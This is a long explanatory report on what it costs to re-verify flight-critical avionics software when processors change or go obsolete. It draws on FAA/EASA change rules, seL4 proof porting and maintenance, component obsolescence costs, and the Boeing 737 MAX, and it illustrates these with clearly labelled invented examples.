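| New board, before the proofs became more general (2023) | A few days to a few weeks |
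| Completing the proof of the C code for 64-bit Arm (2021 or later) | "A few person-years" |

The first estimate comes from Gerwin Klein (2020) on the project's mailing list, the second from his 2023 talk, and the third from a comment by Heiser under his 2021 post. All three come from people who work on the proofs, and none is based on published time records. At $250,000 per person-year, two weeks of work costs about $10,000 and three person-years cost $750,000. The third estimate covers only the work that remained at the time, so the whole port cost more.

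Under the old approach, the work of porting added up even when each port took little effort. Klein reported that each board needed its own copy of the proofs, that checking one copy took more than six hours, and that an error could require repairs in many copies.

A new instruction set costs so much more mainly because of memory protection. Gernot Heiser (2020) described 64-bit Arm as essentially a new port, despite its name, because its kernel-only features differ so much from those of 32-bit Arm. Much of the proof effort concerns address translation, which differs between processor families. Barry (2026) reports that the later security proofs for 64-bit Arm also needed new techniques, because some of one program's data can stay in the processor's registers after another program starts. The company Proofcraft completed these proofs in 2026.

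Heiser expected a port to Power, a processor family long common in avionics, to take significantly more work than a port to 64-bit Arm because Power's address translation is so different. He did not expect anyone to do it, since there was no demand.

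## What must be redone when the hardware changes?

A small hardware change rarely forces a manufacturer to certify its aircraft again. When a supplier replaces a processor, the aircraft normally keeps its type certificate, which is the authority's approval of the whole design. The authority approves the change, and the supplier repeats the verification that the change affects. In a level A computer this can still be a lot of work, because a new processor can affect the timing, the object code and every result obtained on the old chip.

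### When a change needs approval

US regulations classify changes to an approved design as minor or major. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major. According to the FAA, the type certificate holder must determine which kind it is proposing, and some holders can approve a minor change before sending the agency any data.

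For a major change, the applicant must show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the regulations. The FAA explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* that it wants applicants to evaluate the change and its effect, not the entire product again.

The applicant may also have to meet newer regulations than the original design did, but usually only if the change is "significant". A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. A new processor in one computer would rarely meet any of these conditions, and is even less likely to require a new type certificate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires one only for changes so extensive that they need "a substantially complete investigation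 of compliance".

European rules define minor and major changes in almost the same words, but EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* comes with guidance specific to software. If a failure could have major, hazardous or catastrophic effects, a software change should count as major in any of these cases:

- The executable code is level A or B and changes, unless the supplier only varies a parameter within a range it has already verified.
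- The software moves up to or down from level A, B or C.
- The executable code is level C and changes deeply, for example when a company re-engineers it for a new processor.

EASA treats a change to any system as major if the system's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. A new processor in the computer that moves the elevator would be a major change in Europe, even if it ran the same object code. The company would have to submit a certification programme that describes the change, the areas it affects and the compliance work to repeat. This process, which people may call "recertification", covers only that computer and whatever depends on it.

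### How a company decides what to repeat

How the authority approves a change depends on whether it is minor or major. A change impact analysis, a documented study of what the change affects, determines how much verification to repeat. A security report by the Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body, describes the usual approach (AIA, 2022). The company first lists what it will change directly, then looks for other areas the change may affect.

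AC 20-115D, the FAA circular that recognises DO-178C, covers software approved under earlier editions. If the software is unchanged, its service record is acceptable and its software level is high enough, the original approval can serve for the new installation. If the software needs modification, the company analyses the impact, carries out the verification shown to be necessary, and summarises the results for the authority. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists changes to the processor, other hardware and tools among the things to analyse.

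DO-178C has a section on moving software to a new environment. If a new compiler or new compiler options change the object code, results obtained from the old object code may no longer be valid. If the processor changes, the developer cannot reuse earlier results about the hardware/software interface, and must rerun the integration tests and repeat the hardware/software compatibility reviews.

A 2003 FAA order, since replaced, gives more detailed instructions. The company traces the change through requirements, design, code and tests, then checks timing, memory, data flow, control flow, input and output, and partitioning. The company cannot use the number of changed lines of code to decide that a change is minor, and a hardware change may not alter any. The order also gives examples of when a change could harm safety, such as when less than 10% of the available time or less than 5% of the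 memory remains free.

On a four-core chip, the upper bound on the running time of the program that corrects sensor readings is 195 of the 200 microseconds allowed. That leaves less than 3% to spare, compared with about half on the old processor, so the program's supplier would have to treat the lost margin as a possible safety problem.

### Evidence about the chip itself

The company also needs evidence about the processor. DO-254, the hardware counterpart of DO-178C, covers design assurance for airborne electronics, but it suits commercial processors poorly because chip companies design them for a much larger market than aviation and keep many design details secret. Thornton (2001), in *Review of Pending Guidance and Industry Findings on Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Electronics*, concluded that such parts would probably not achieve the assurance needed at levels A and B without other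 safeguards. Mahapatra and Ahmad (2006) concluded that DO-254 would probably be inadequate for evaluating future microprocessors. The FAA and EASA have since issued further guidance on commercial parts.

Some of the confidence in an old chip comes from years of use in many products, which tend to expose its defects. A new replacement has no such record. Thornton also notes that chip suppliers are free to change how they make a part. The avionics company may therefore have to assess a change it did not ask for.

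### Replacing a processor in the same family

Suppose a flight computer runs the level A elevator software, including *limit*, in one partition and a level D maintenance program in another. The supplier replaces the processor with a newer one from the same family. The instruction set, integer sizes and rounding stay the same, but the new chip has a different cache and interrupt controller. The supplier rewrites a small amount of code that accesses the hardware, then recompiles everything with settings for the new chip.

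In the table, "re-run" means the supplier repeats an existing check to get a new result, while "rebuilt" means the check itself has to change.

| Evidence | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements reviews | Kept, with one exception | The software must do the same things, but the supplier reviews compatibility with the new processor again |
| Source proofs of functions like *limit* | Re-run | They should still pass, because integer sizes and rounding are the same |
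| Source proofs of hardware access | Rebuilt | The code, addresses and device behavior are new |
| Object-code checks | Re-run | The compiler now produces different instructions |
| Tests on target | Re-run, with some new cases | Most test cases still apply, but the old results came from the old chip |
| Worst-case execution time | Rebuilt | The analysis needs a model of the new cache and pipeline |
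| Stack use | Re-run | The new object code may use more stack, as may the new interrupt handling |
| Partitioning | Partly rebuilt | The rules stay the same, but the cache and interrupts that could break them have changed |
| Evidence about the chip | Rebuilt | The known defects, settings and service record are those of a different part |

If the new chip could run the old object code unchanged, the supplier could keep the object-code checks and most of the stack analysis, but would still have to repeat the tests and the timing analysis.

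Tool qualification mostly carries over too. Under the FAA's 2003 order, a company could reuse it if the tool's version and use were exactly the same as before. A timing analyser with a new processor model would probably not meet that condition, so the supplier would need to extend the tool's qualification.

System-level guidance sorts the parts of a changed design similarly. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* lists four categories: unmodified and unaffected, affected, modified, and new. *Limit* is "affected" because its object code and processor are different, although nobody edited it. Most of the work in this example concerns affected software.

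### Moving to a multicore chip

Suppose the new chip has four cores, and the supplier wants to run flight control on one and the maintenance program on another. Two nearly identical documents apply, EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). They cover chips with at least two active cores if the hardware or any of the software is level A, B or C. A supplier can avoid them by switching off all but one core, but loses the extra computing power. They also exclude cores that run the same program in lockstep so that the system can compare their outputs.

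At levels A and B, the supplier must meet nine objectives. The main new task is to find every interference channel (any route by which software on one core could disturb software on another) and verify that the chosen protection works. The supplier must also show that the programs' combined demand never exceeds what the chip can provide, and that the equipment detects and contains failures inside the chip.

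| Evidence | Status | Difference from the single-core replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements reviews | Mostly kept | The supplier adds requirements for sharing the chip and handling its failures |
| Source proofs | Re-run, some rebuilt | A proof may assume that no other program changes its data, which is false for data that two cores share |
| Object-code checks and stack use | Re-run | Little difference |
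| Tests on target | Re-run, with additions | Some tests may need all the software running at once |
| Worst-case execution time | Rebuilt | The bound may depend on the programs on other cores |
| Partitioning | Rebuilt | It must also limit how much each core uses shared memory and connections |
| Interference analysis | New | A single-core chip did not need one |

The amount of testing depends largely on whether the chip and its operating system provide robust partitioning, which means that no program can corrupt another's memory or use more than its share of time and resources, whatever the other cores are doing. The supplier can then verify each program and its execution time separately. Otherwise, the supplier must show for each program that interference is absent or under control. If it cannot show this for a program, it must test that program on the chip with all the other software running.

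Partitioning also affects later changes. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA (2020), suggested adding a warning to the draft European text that anyone making a later modification would have to show that the partitioning still held, or run the chip tests that the supplier had avoided during the first approval. Suppose four programs share a chip and each changes twice a year. With robust partitioning, the supplier verifies only the changed programs, which means eight verifications a year. Without it, each change could affect all four programs, so the supplier could need 32.

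### Reusable components

Developers can limit rework by getting approval for software that several products can use. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (AC 20-148, 2004) explains how to do this for software such as operating systems and libraries. For every applicable objective, the developer states whether its evidence deserves full, partial or no credit, the assumptions behind that evidence, and what work remains for the company that installs the component. The FAA issues an acceptance letter after it approves a product containing the component. Later projects can use the component without another FAA review of its data if the component is unchanged and they stay within the letter's limits.

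A reusable component saves most of the work on requirements, design and source code, but much less of the work that a new processor creates. The circular's examples of work for the installing company include timing and memory analysis, integration tests on the hardware, and robustness tests. Most of these also appear as "re-run" or "rebuilt" in the processor example. The credit can also depend on the developer's assumptions. A developer might assume, for example, that the source code, compiler and compiler options stay the same, and a company that changes any of them loses the credit that depends on it.

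RTEMS, an open-source operating system, runs on many kinds of computer, so its developers cannot promise that an operation will finish within a certain number of microseconds. Huber, one of the developers, proposed expressing its performance requirements as benchmarks that each project runs on its own hardware.

Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reports that the first accepted component was a level C program that compresses speech in a radio. The radio flew on a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737-800, but the program's acceptance covered only the hardware it ran on, so moving it to other hardware would have meant redoing some of the work. LynuxWorks was seeking level A acceptance for the core of an operating system and a library. BAE Systems found that using the scheme for helicopter flight controls would cost more than the traditional approach for that one application. Its software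 director said he would have been willing to go first if he had four or five similar applications.

Some assumptions don't depend on the hardware. The article's example is a library that draws the horizon on a cockpit display and was written for aircraft that never bank more than 90 degrees. The library may be wrong for an aircraft that can bank further, even on the same processor.

### Accepting a system in parts

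Modular avionics, in which many programs share a computer, offers another way to limit rework. DO-297, issued in 2005, lets an authority accept the computer first, then each program, then the assembled system and its installation in the aircraft. It also defines separate tasks for changing and reusing parts. A company can change one program without repeating the verification of the others, provided partitioning keeps them apart.

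This incremental approach works best when only one program changes. A new processor changes the computer that every program runs on, so the supplier has to repeat the acceptance of the computer and check each program's timing on it. The programs' requirements, designs and source-level evidence can remain valid. Engineers at Thales call the approach efficient but give no cost figures. They also consider a separate partition too cumbersome for small pieces of code.

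In *Reducing Certification Granularity to Increase Adaptability of Avionics Software*, Rayrole, Faura and Gatti (2017) describe their own proposal, which they presented in 2013. It divides the software more finely, separating out the few lines that are likely to change. In their example, a program shuts down some of an aircraft's computers when power runs short, and the company assembling the system writes the rule for choosing which ones.

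The engineer writes the rule in a restricted language without pointers. A compiler translates it into simple instructions that do not depend on the processor, and a program called a container carries them out in flight. For each version of the hardware and operating system, the computer's supplier provides a table of the longest time each instruction can take. The compiler uses these tables to calculate the rule's worst-case execution time for each version. At start-up, the container does not run the rule if the table for its computer is missing, or if the rule needs more time or memory than it is allotted.

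Suppose *limit* used this method. It makes at most two comparisons and returns one value. If the table allows 30 cycles for a comparison and 20 for a return, the bound is 30 + 30 + 20 = 80 cycles. If a new processor needs 20 and 15, the bound is 20 + 20 + 15 = 55 cycles. The compiler can calculate the new bound without anyone analyzing *limit* again.

Someone must still produce the new table and verify the container on the new processor. The compiler and container also need at least the same assurance level as the computer. On a chip with caches, whoever builds the table of worst cases would have to treat nearly every memory access as slow, so the bound could be far too high. On a multicore chip, they would also have to allow for interference. Rayrole and colleagues describe a design and an example but do not report savings from a real aircraft. The proposal suits small rules that change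 often, but it would not remove most of the work of replacing a processor.

### What the rework costs

The FAA and EASA documents describe what to repeat but do not estimate the cost. Aviation Today quoted Nick Bloom, an engineering manager at Rockwell Collins, in 2005 as saying that getting approval to reuse software could take more than 50% of the effort of the first certification if a different FAA office was involved. Much of that effort went into explaining the software to the new office and going through additional reviews. This is one manager's estimate, and it does not separate out the effort caused by new hardware, so it cannot be used to work out the cost of replacing a processor.

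Another figure in the article suggests how much a supplier saves by keeping its source-level evidence. Bob Morris of LynuxWorks said that one person could scrutinise about 20 lines of level A code a day, and that an operating-system kernel might have 100,000 to 200,000 lines. At that rate, a kernel would take 5,000 to 10,000 working days, or roughly 23 to 45 person-years, and cost about $6 million to $11 million at $250,000 per person-year. Morris was selling a product meant to spare customers this expense, so he may have overstated the work, but even half that amount would be a good reason to keep hardware-specific code separate from the rest.

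### Does proof make a hardware change cheaper?

Proof probably makes a hardware change slightly cheaper for ordinary functions. The supplier can re-run the proof of *limit* without test hardware, but must again show that the new object code preserves the proved properties.

The next table uses invented figures for a level A component with 40 functions after a processor replacement. One supplier verified the functions with unit tests and another with unit proofs.

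| Work after the change | With unit tests | With unit proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting test programs to the new board | 6 days | – |
| Re-running checks and examining results | 4 days | 1 day |
| Checking the new object code | 2 days | 5 days |
| Integration tests, timing and partitioning | 60 days | 60 days |
| Total | 72 days | 66 days |

Proof saves only 8% here, because most of the work is the same for both suppliers. That advantage would disappear if four of the functions accessed the hardware directly and each needed three days of new specification and proof, compared with one day of new tests. The totals would then be 78 days with proofs and 76 with tests.

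Proof can take much more work when it concerns the machine itself. seL4's proof for 64-bit Arm, for example, took person-years. A test suite would be far easier to move to new hardware, but it would not show that programs stay isolated from each other for every possible input. Similarly, measuring a program's running time on the new chip takes less work than modelling the chip for a static analyser, but it gives no guaranteed upper bound on that time.

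Souyris and colleagues mentioned that unit tests can reveal hardware defects. A supplier that has dropped its unit tests also loses this chance to find defects when it moves to a new chip, which is when it knows least about the hardware.

A hardware change is also a difficult time to start using proof. EASA's guidance treats a change as major if the company shows compliance by methods that the authority has not previously accepted for that kind of change. Under AC 20-115D, a company that wants to use formal methods while modifying DO-178B software can keep its old processes only if the FAA accepted those methods on an earlier certified project. Otherwise it must update all its software processes to DO-178C, including those for qualifying tools. That update could easily cost more than the proofs would save on one processor replacement.

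## What does it cost to keep old processors in service?

A supplier that keeps its old processor can avoid most of the rework that a new one would cause. But chip makers stop producing processors long before airlines stop flying the aircraft that use them. The supplier then has to find old chips, copy them, or pay for verification on a new processor.

### Why the chips run out

Aircraft and their electronics typically last 20 years or more, while chip makers replace their products every 2 to 7 years, according to *Obsolescence and Life Cycle Management for Avionics* (Wilkinson, 2015), a report the avionics company Honeywell produced for the FAA. Chip makers usually announce the end of a product only 6 to 12 months before they stop taking orders. An aerospace initiative asked them for five years' notice, but only about five manufacturers were using its specification, and their use was limited.

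Aerospace companies have little influence over how long chips stay in production because they buy so few. The best-known figures come from a March 1998 talk by Lloyd Condra of Boeing, reproduced in *Planning for the impact of Electronic Component Obsolescence on future avionics design* (Ingram-Cotton and Condra, 1998). Components then had production lives of 3 to 6 years, and commercial aerospace accounted for less than 0.5% of demand. It spent $173 million a year on electronic parts, including $22 million on about 300,000 microprocessors. Intel's sales alone were $25 billion. Boeing's numbers are rough because it scaled them up from data on about 30% of the components in its own airliners.

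Newer figures include military equipment, so they are not directly comparable. Wilkinson puts the military and aerospace share of chip sales at 1.1% in 2011. Market Glass' *Semiconductor in Military and Aerospace* estimates 2024 sales of $12.1 billion, which is 1.9% of the $630.5 billion world total in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (2026). The two estimates may define the category differently, so the share may not have grown. It is probably falling now, because demand for AI chips has expanded the rest of the market so quickly. IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026) gives a projection of $1.5 trillion for total chip sales in 2026. If military and aerospace sales grow by 4.8% a year, as Market Glass forecasts, their share that year will be about 0.9%.

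### What a supplier can do

When a processor goes out of production, the supplier can stop selling the equipment. Otherwise it has four main options, which Wilkinson describes:

- **Lifetime purchase.** The supplier places one last order, large enough for all future production and repairs. The chip stays the same, so the evidence stays valid. A smaller "bridge" purchase lasts only until a planned redesign.
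- **Aftermarket part.** Companies such as Rochester Electronics take over the designs and tooling of discontinued chips and make small batches. They usually charge many times the original price and can typically make only older, simpler types. Brokers sell leftover stock too, but many of their parts have turned out to be used or counterfeit.
- **Emulated part.** Engineers reproduce the old processor in a new chip, which then runs the old object code. Some copies match the original clock cycle for clock cycle, which could preserve the timing evidence as well.
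- **Redesign.** The supplier adopts a new processor, recompiles the software and repeats the verification that the change affects.

Emulation could suit a supplier with a large investment in proofs and tests, and Wilkinson expects that it may reduce the cost of recertification. The supplier still needs evidence that the copy behaves like the original processor. If it buys the processor design from another company, it often cannot get the development records required under DO-254, the hardware standard.

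Redesign can also require the original compiler and the obsolete workstation it ran on, which some avionics companies simulate on modern machines.

### Published costs

The US Department of Defense publishes average costs for dealing with obsolete parts. Mandelbaum and Patterson (2022), in *New DMSMS Resolutions*, give these figures in 2022 dollars:

| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Lifetime purchase | $6,000 |
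| New source for the same part | $302,000 |
| Redesign of the assembly containing the part | $1.25 million |
| Redeveloped part, including emulation | $1.92 million |
| Complex redesign or system replacement | $11.8 million |

The $6,000 average for a lifetime purchase does not include the parts. Most of the averages come from a 2014 survey, and the Defense Standardization Program Office (2015) explains that its analysts removed procurement costs because they were outside the survey's scope. The $6,000 is therefore roughly the cost of arranging the purchase.

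The survey covered 4,562 cases from 28 organizations, but only about 1% were complex redesigns. The average cost of a complex redesign had a 95% confidence interval of $7.1 million to $13.4 million in the prices of the time. Mandelbaum and Patterson call their figures for new sources and redeveloped parts preliminary, because they had few data points and relied partly on engineering judgement. The averages also combine aircraft with ships and ground equipment, and electronics with mechanical parts. They do not measure the cost of verifying level A software again for a civil authority.

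### A lifetime purchase compared with a redesign

That missing cost often decides which option is cheaper, as an invented example shows. Suppose a supplier expects to need 8,000 processors over the next 20 years, and that:

- The old processor costs $200, and the supplier buys 10,000 in case it has underestimated demand.
- Storage costs $50,000 a year.
- The supplier could earn 5% a year on the money it spends on stock. On average half the stock remains, so this costs another $50,000 a year.
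- Redesigning the circuit board costs $1.2 million, close to the military average.
- The new processor also costs $200 and stays in production for all 20 years.

The purchase costs $2 million for chips, $1 million for storage and $1 million in lost interest, or $4 million in all. The redesign costs $1.6 million for chips and $1.2 million for the board, plus whatever the supplier spends on verification. The table uses a rate of $250,000 per person-year.

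| Re-verification | Person-years | Total cost of redesign | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 2 | $3.3 million | Redesign, by $0.7 million |
| $1.2 million | 4.8 | $4.0 million | Neither |
| $4.0 million | 16 | $6.8 million | Purchase, by $2.8 million |
| $10.0 million | 40 | $12.8 million | Purchase, by $8.8 million |

For level A software, the third row is more realistic than the first. In the earlier example of a processor replacement, a component with 40 functions needed 72 days of work. At the same rate, a program with fifty such components would need about 16 person-years. Proofs reduced the work by 8% in that example. The same reduction here would save $320,000, and the purchase would still cost much less than the replacement.

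The assumption that the new processor stays in production for 20 years favors redesign. If the supplier had to redesign a second time, the total in the first row would rise to $5 million, and the purchase would be cheaper in that row too.

Larger quantities favor redesign. With ten times as many processors and the same storage cost, the purchase would cost $31 million, and redesign would be cheaper unless verification cost more than $13.8 million. But aircraft rarely need that many. Boeing's 1998 figures imply that the commercial aerospace industry bought about 5,000 of each type of microprocessor a year, at an average of $73 each.

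A lifetime purchase also depends on a forecast of aircraft orders and repairs decades ahead. If the stock runs out early, the supplier has to pay for the redesign as well. If a new airspace rule makes the equipment unusable, the remaining chips may be worthless. Wilkinson notes that several products often draw on the same stock, so one can use up the chips that another needs.

A bridge purchase reduces these risks by postponing the redesign. At 5% interest, spending $5.2 million on a redesign ten years from now is equivalent to spending about $3.2 million today. The supplier may also be able to combine the redesign with an upgrade that would require much of the same verification anyway.

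### Lee's fifty-year stockpile

The most widely repeated account of stockpiling processors comes from Edward Lee, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical processes. Lee (2006) writes in *Cyber-Physical Systems* that the manufacturer of a fly-by-wire aircraft, which pilots control through computers, is "forced to purchase, all at once" a 50-year supply of microprocessors. The chips must all come from the same production line and be made with the same masks, the templates that define a chip's circuits.

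The 2006 paper does not name the manufacturer. In slides for a 2011 talk, *Time for High-Confidence Software Systems*, Lee repeats the account under the heading "A Story" and names the aircraft as the Boeing 777. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) applies the account to both Boeing and Airbus and gives the production run as "perhaps, 50 years". Lee cites no source for the stockpile in any of the three.

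Lee uses the account to illustrate the argument that C programs do not specify their own timing, so a manufacturer that changes the chip has to repeat the expensive certification. This overstates the rework, since normally only the affected verification has to be repeated. The argument also gives a reason why a manufacturer might want a stockpile, but no evidence that one exists.

Neither Boeing nor Airbus appears to have confirmed the account publicly, and there is some evidence against it. In slides from 1998, Condra asked how Boeing should build and support aircraft when components "will change every five years", and why the industry has to "re-certify so often". A company with 50 years of chips in storage would have less reason to ask. But the slides are about electronic components in general, so Boeing could still have made a special purchase for the 777's flight controls.

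Wilkinson writes that equipment suppliers, rather than aircraft makers, usually buy the chips after the chip maker announces the end of production. They try to buy enough to last until the next redesign or the end of the product. Honeywell, for example, has a system for tracking its stocks of obsolete components across several factories. Wilkinson also writes that recompiling and recertifying for a new processor is frequently the only option, so suppliers evidently do change processors. Large final purchases are well documented, but a single purchase for a 50-year production run is not.

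### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing kept the 737 MAX's old computers while it changed their software. Authorities grounded the aircraft in March 2019 after two crashes in which an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing then began revising the software. Whitney (2020), summarising an article in *The Verge*, reports that the aircraft has 16-bit, single-core processors. A Boeing spokesperson told *The Verge*, "We do not anticipate changes to the hardware." The FAA required new flight-control software when it cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

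Some commentators argued that the old processors could not cope with the new software. In June 2019, the press reported that during a test an FAA pilot had experienced delays in a crucial step for stabilising the aircraft. Moon of Alabama (2019), a blog, quoted the report and suggested that the extra calculations for MCAS had overloaded the processor. The blog inferred this from the delay without measuring the processor's load. The delay could also have come from the order in which the software carried out its tasks. The press report said it was unclear whether the problem required new hardware.

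Boeing also does not say in its statement why it kept the processors. Avoiding certification work is a plausible motive, but new computers would also have taken time to design, build and install in hundreds of grounded aircraft, and the old ones had a long service record. *The Verge* gave these "reliable, if unspectacular" computers part of the credit for the safety record of the previous 737 generation.

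### Other reasons to keep old parts

Certification cost is one of several reasons for keeping an old processor. The procedure for approving a change can also be a burden in itself. AVSI's *Redesign Existing Hardware Due to Obsolete Parts* describes an industry project that agreed with the FAA on a simpler process for introducing redesigned circuit boards. Some suppliers also sell too few units to recover the cost of a redesign, even without the cost of verification.

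Newer chips can also be physically less suitable for aircraft. Condra warned in 1998 that the available components were made for computers and consumer electronics and tolerated only a narrow range of temperatures. *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Airborne Electronic Hardware Issues and Emerging Solutions* (Condra, Horan and colleagues, 2017) adds that as circuits shrink, neutrons in the atmosphere can disturb them over a wider range of energies. It also lists chips that wear out too soon among the industry's problems.

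Because of European restrictions on lead, chip makers changed the metal coatings on their parts, and Wilkinson reports that the new tin coatings can grow "whiskers", which cause failures that the older parts did not have. Some lead-free chips also need a higher soldering temperature than a supplier's existing process provides, so the supplier may have to change how it builds the whole board.

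## What does it cost to keep a proof valid as the software changes?

Software may change even if the processor stays the same. Boeing, for example, kept the 737 MAX's computers but had to revise their flight-control software. When verified software changes, someone has to make its proofs hold again, which engineers call proof maintenance. The cost depends more on how many proofs rely on what changed than on how many lines of code changed.

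### How one changed line breaks a proof

Suppose, in an invented example, that a flight computer stores its current elevator command in a variable named *command*. An invariant requires *command* to stay between −20 and 20 degrees. The function *nudge* adds a small adjustment *d*:

1. Set *next* to *command* + *d*.
2. If *next* is above 20, set it to 20.
3. If *next* is below −20, set it to −20.
4. Set *command* to *next*.

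The contract's precondition is that *d* is between −5 and 5, and its postcondition is that *command* changes by at most 5 degrees. The proof must show that every path through *nudge* satisfies the postcondition and preserves the invariant.

An engineer replaces 20 with 25 in line 2, because a new version of the aircraft has an elevator that can move further in one direction. The postcondition still holds, and so does the invariant if *next* is below −20. The proof fails on the path where neither limit applies, because the prover has to show that *next* is at most 20 but can establish only that it is at most 25. For example, if *command* is 18 and *d* is 4, the new command is 22.

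A person has to decide what the failure means. If the 25 was a typing error, the proof has caught a bug. If it was intentional, the invariant is out of date and its upper limit should be 25. The proof of *nudge* then passes again, but every other function that relies on the invariant needs checking:

| Function | What its proof needs | Result with the new limit |
|---|---|---|
| *reset* sets the command to 0 | 0 is within the limits | Passes |
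| *show* draws the command on a scale from −30 to 30 | The command fits the scale | Still true, but a handwritten proof may need editing |
| *send* transmits the command in hundredths of a degree, as a 12-bit number | The number is at most 2,047 | Fails, because 25 degrees becomes 2,500 |

Functions that call *nudge* and rely only on its 5-degree postcondition are unaffected. But *send* now has a real error, even though nobody edited it. Someone has to enlarge the number it transmits, change the program that receives it, and update both specifications.

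### Re-running proofs and rewriting them

With an automatic tool, an engineer re-runs the analysis and examines what fails, as Airbus does with its unit proofs. The tool looks for a new proof each time, so it would probably handle *show* without an engineer's help.

A handwritten proof is a script of instructions for a proof assistant. If the script for *show* uses a fact named "command is at most 20", the script stops working when that fact disappears, even though the conclusion is still true. Someone has to find the problem and edit the script.

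Most of seL4's correctness proofs are handwritten, as Heiser notes on his blog. Proofs for the tools around the kernel are more automated. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) describes "push-button" proofs for a small library that programs use to communicate through seL4.

The next table uses invented figures for a program with 200 functions, each with its own proof. The automatic tool fails on 10% of the proofs that a change affects, and each failure takes half a day to resolve. Half of the affected handwritten proofs need editing, and each edit takes a day.

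| What changes | Proofs affected | Average work, automatic | Average work, handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inside of one function | 1 | 0.05 days | 0.5 days |
| A contract that nine callers use | 10 | 0.5 days | 5 days |
| An invariant that every function uses | 200 | 10 days | 100 days |

Each of the three changes could be a one-line edit. Unit proof mostly involves changes like the first two, while a kernel has many invariants that nearly everything depends on.

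### seL4 since 2009

The seL4 proof grew from about 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2016, when Klein gave a talk on it. Andronick put it at a million in 2019, and Heiser put it at "well over a million" in March 2026. In the 2016 talk, Klein quoted a colleague's conclusion: "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever." By then the team had spent longer maintaining the proof than creating it, which took from 2005 to 2009.

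These line counts are a poor measure of the upkeep. Many of the new lines prove additional properties or adapt old proofs to other processors, while repairing an existing line takes work but doesn't make the proof longer. A proof's size does make it harder to maintain, though. Klein reported that learning Isabelle was easy, but that finding one's way through the "500kloc proof jungle" was hard.

Some changes to a proof come from new features, ports and optimisations of the code. In *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*, Klein and Kolanski (2021) also list new properties to prove, reorganisation that makes the proofs faster or cleaner, and updates to the prover.

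Adding one feature can require updates to several proofs. In 2025, the team added a permission that lets a program send a type of interrupt on Arm processors. A copy of the proof repository from that July, Kolanski (2025), *seL4-L4.verified/proof*, shows updates for this feature in at least five main directories, including those for the integrity and confidentiality proofs. One update was to a RISC-V proof, even though the feature is for Arm.

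Smaller features can have similar effects. A 2016 change limited the priority that a thread could give itself or another thread, and the proof work for it included fixes to the specifications and invariants (Beeren, 2016, *SELFOUR-276*). These records show where people made changes, but not how long the work took.

The team also maintains several verified versions of the kernel in parallel. According to *seL4 verification roadmap* (Kolanski, Andronick and Klein, 2022), any change to the kernel code, even an optimisation, requires updated proofs for all of them. When the proofs covered five main variants, a single change could therefore mean repairing the proofs for all five.

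Having to update proofs can discourage developers from tidying the code. One seL4 constant marks the top of the memory available to programs, but on some platforms it is the last usable address and on others it is the address after that. In version 16.0.0, the seL4 Foundation kept the inconsistency because fixing it would break existing programs and require proof updates. Instead, it added a new constant and advised developers to stop using the old one.

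To keep the code and proofs consistent, the team's servers check the proofs automatically whenever either changes, and record which version of the proofs applies to which version of the code. Many contributors work on features or boards that have no proofs. Their edits should not affect the verified versions, but Klein and Kolanski report that they sometimes do. A quick test therefore shows contributors whether the verified code has changed, before anyone starts the full check, which takes hours.

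### The mixed-criticality extension

The largest new feature in seL4, usually called MCS, supports mixed-criticality systems, in which safety-critical and less important programs share a processor. Giving the critical program the highest priority is not always enough. In Heiser's example, a control loop runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds of processor time each time. If nothing can interrupt it, the computer may lose network packets while the loop runs. With MCS, the network driver can interrupt the loop, but for no more than 2 microseconds in every 10. The loop still gets 80% of the processor and finishes in about 25 milliseconds.

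The kernel enforces such limits by treating time as a resource that programs need permission to use, much as it treats memory. McInerney, who worked on the proof, reports that this added about 15% to the code. The extension introduced new system calls and kinds of kernel object, and made many existing functions much longer. It also required new invariants and affected old ones.

One loop in the new code shows why the effects spread. The kernel stores each program's time allowance as a series of chunks that become available at different moments. The first chunk must be at least twice as long as the kernel's own worst-case execution time. If it is too short, the loop merges it with the next chunk, one at a time, until it is long enough.

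Suppose the kernel's worst-case execution time is 10 microseconds, so the first chunk must be at least 20 microseconds. If the chunks are 8, 7 and 15 microseconds long, the kernel merges the first two to get 15, adds the third to get 30, and stops. If there are only the first two chunks, it runs out of chunks before reaching 20.

To prove that the loop always ends, the team needed a new system-wide invariant that every allowance totals at least twice the worst-case execution time. Every kernel operation has to preserve this invariant, including those that existed before MCS.

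The team also had to prove that adding chunks together cannot cause an overflow and that the C code matches the specification. The code stores the chunks in an array that wraps round from the end to the beginning, whereas the specification uses a simple list.

Mixed-criticality support for seL4 was already on the roadmap in Klein's 2016 talk. Heiser (2022) reported in *The seL4 Report* that the team finished the first step of the correctness proof, down to the executable specification, in January 2022. That year, Kolanski and colleagues had funding only to start the second step, down to the C code. A donation from the company XCalibyte later paid for a framework covering the kernel's roughly 500 C functions. The seL4 Foundation announced this in *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* and appealed for more funding.

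In March 2026, Heiser expected the verification to be complete in 2027. By July, Proofcraft had finished the functional correctness proof for 64-bit RISC-V, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm under a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. MCS can become the standard version of seL4 once all the existing proofs cover it, including those for security and object code.

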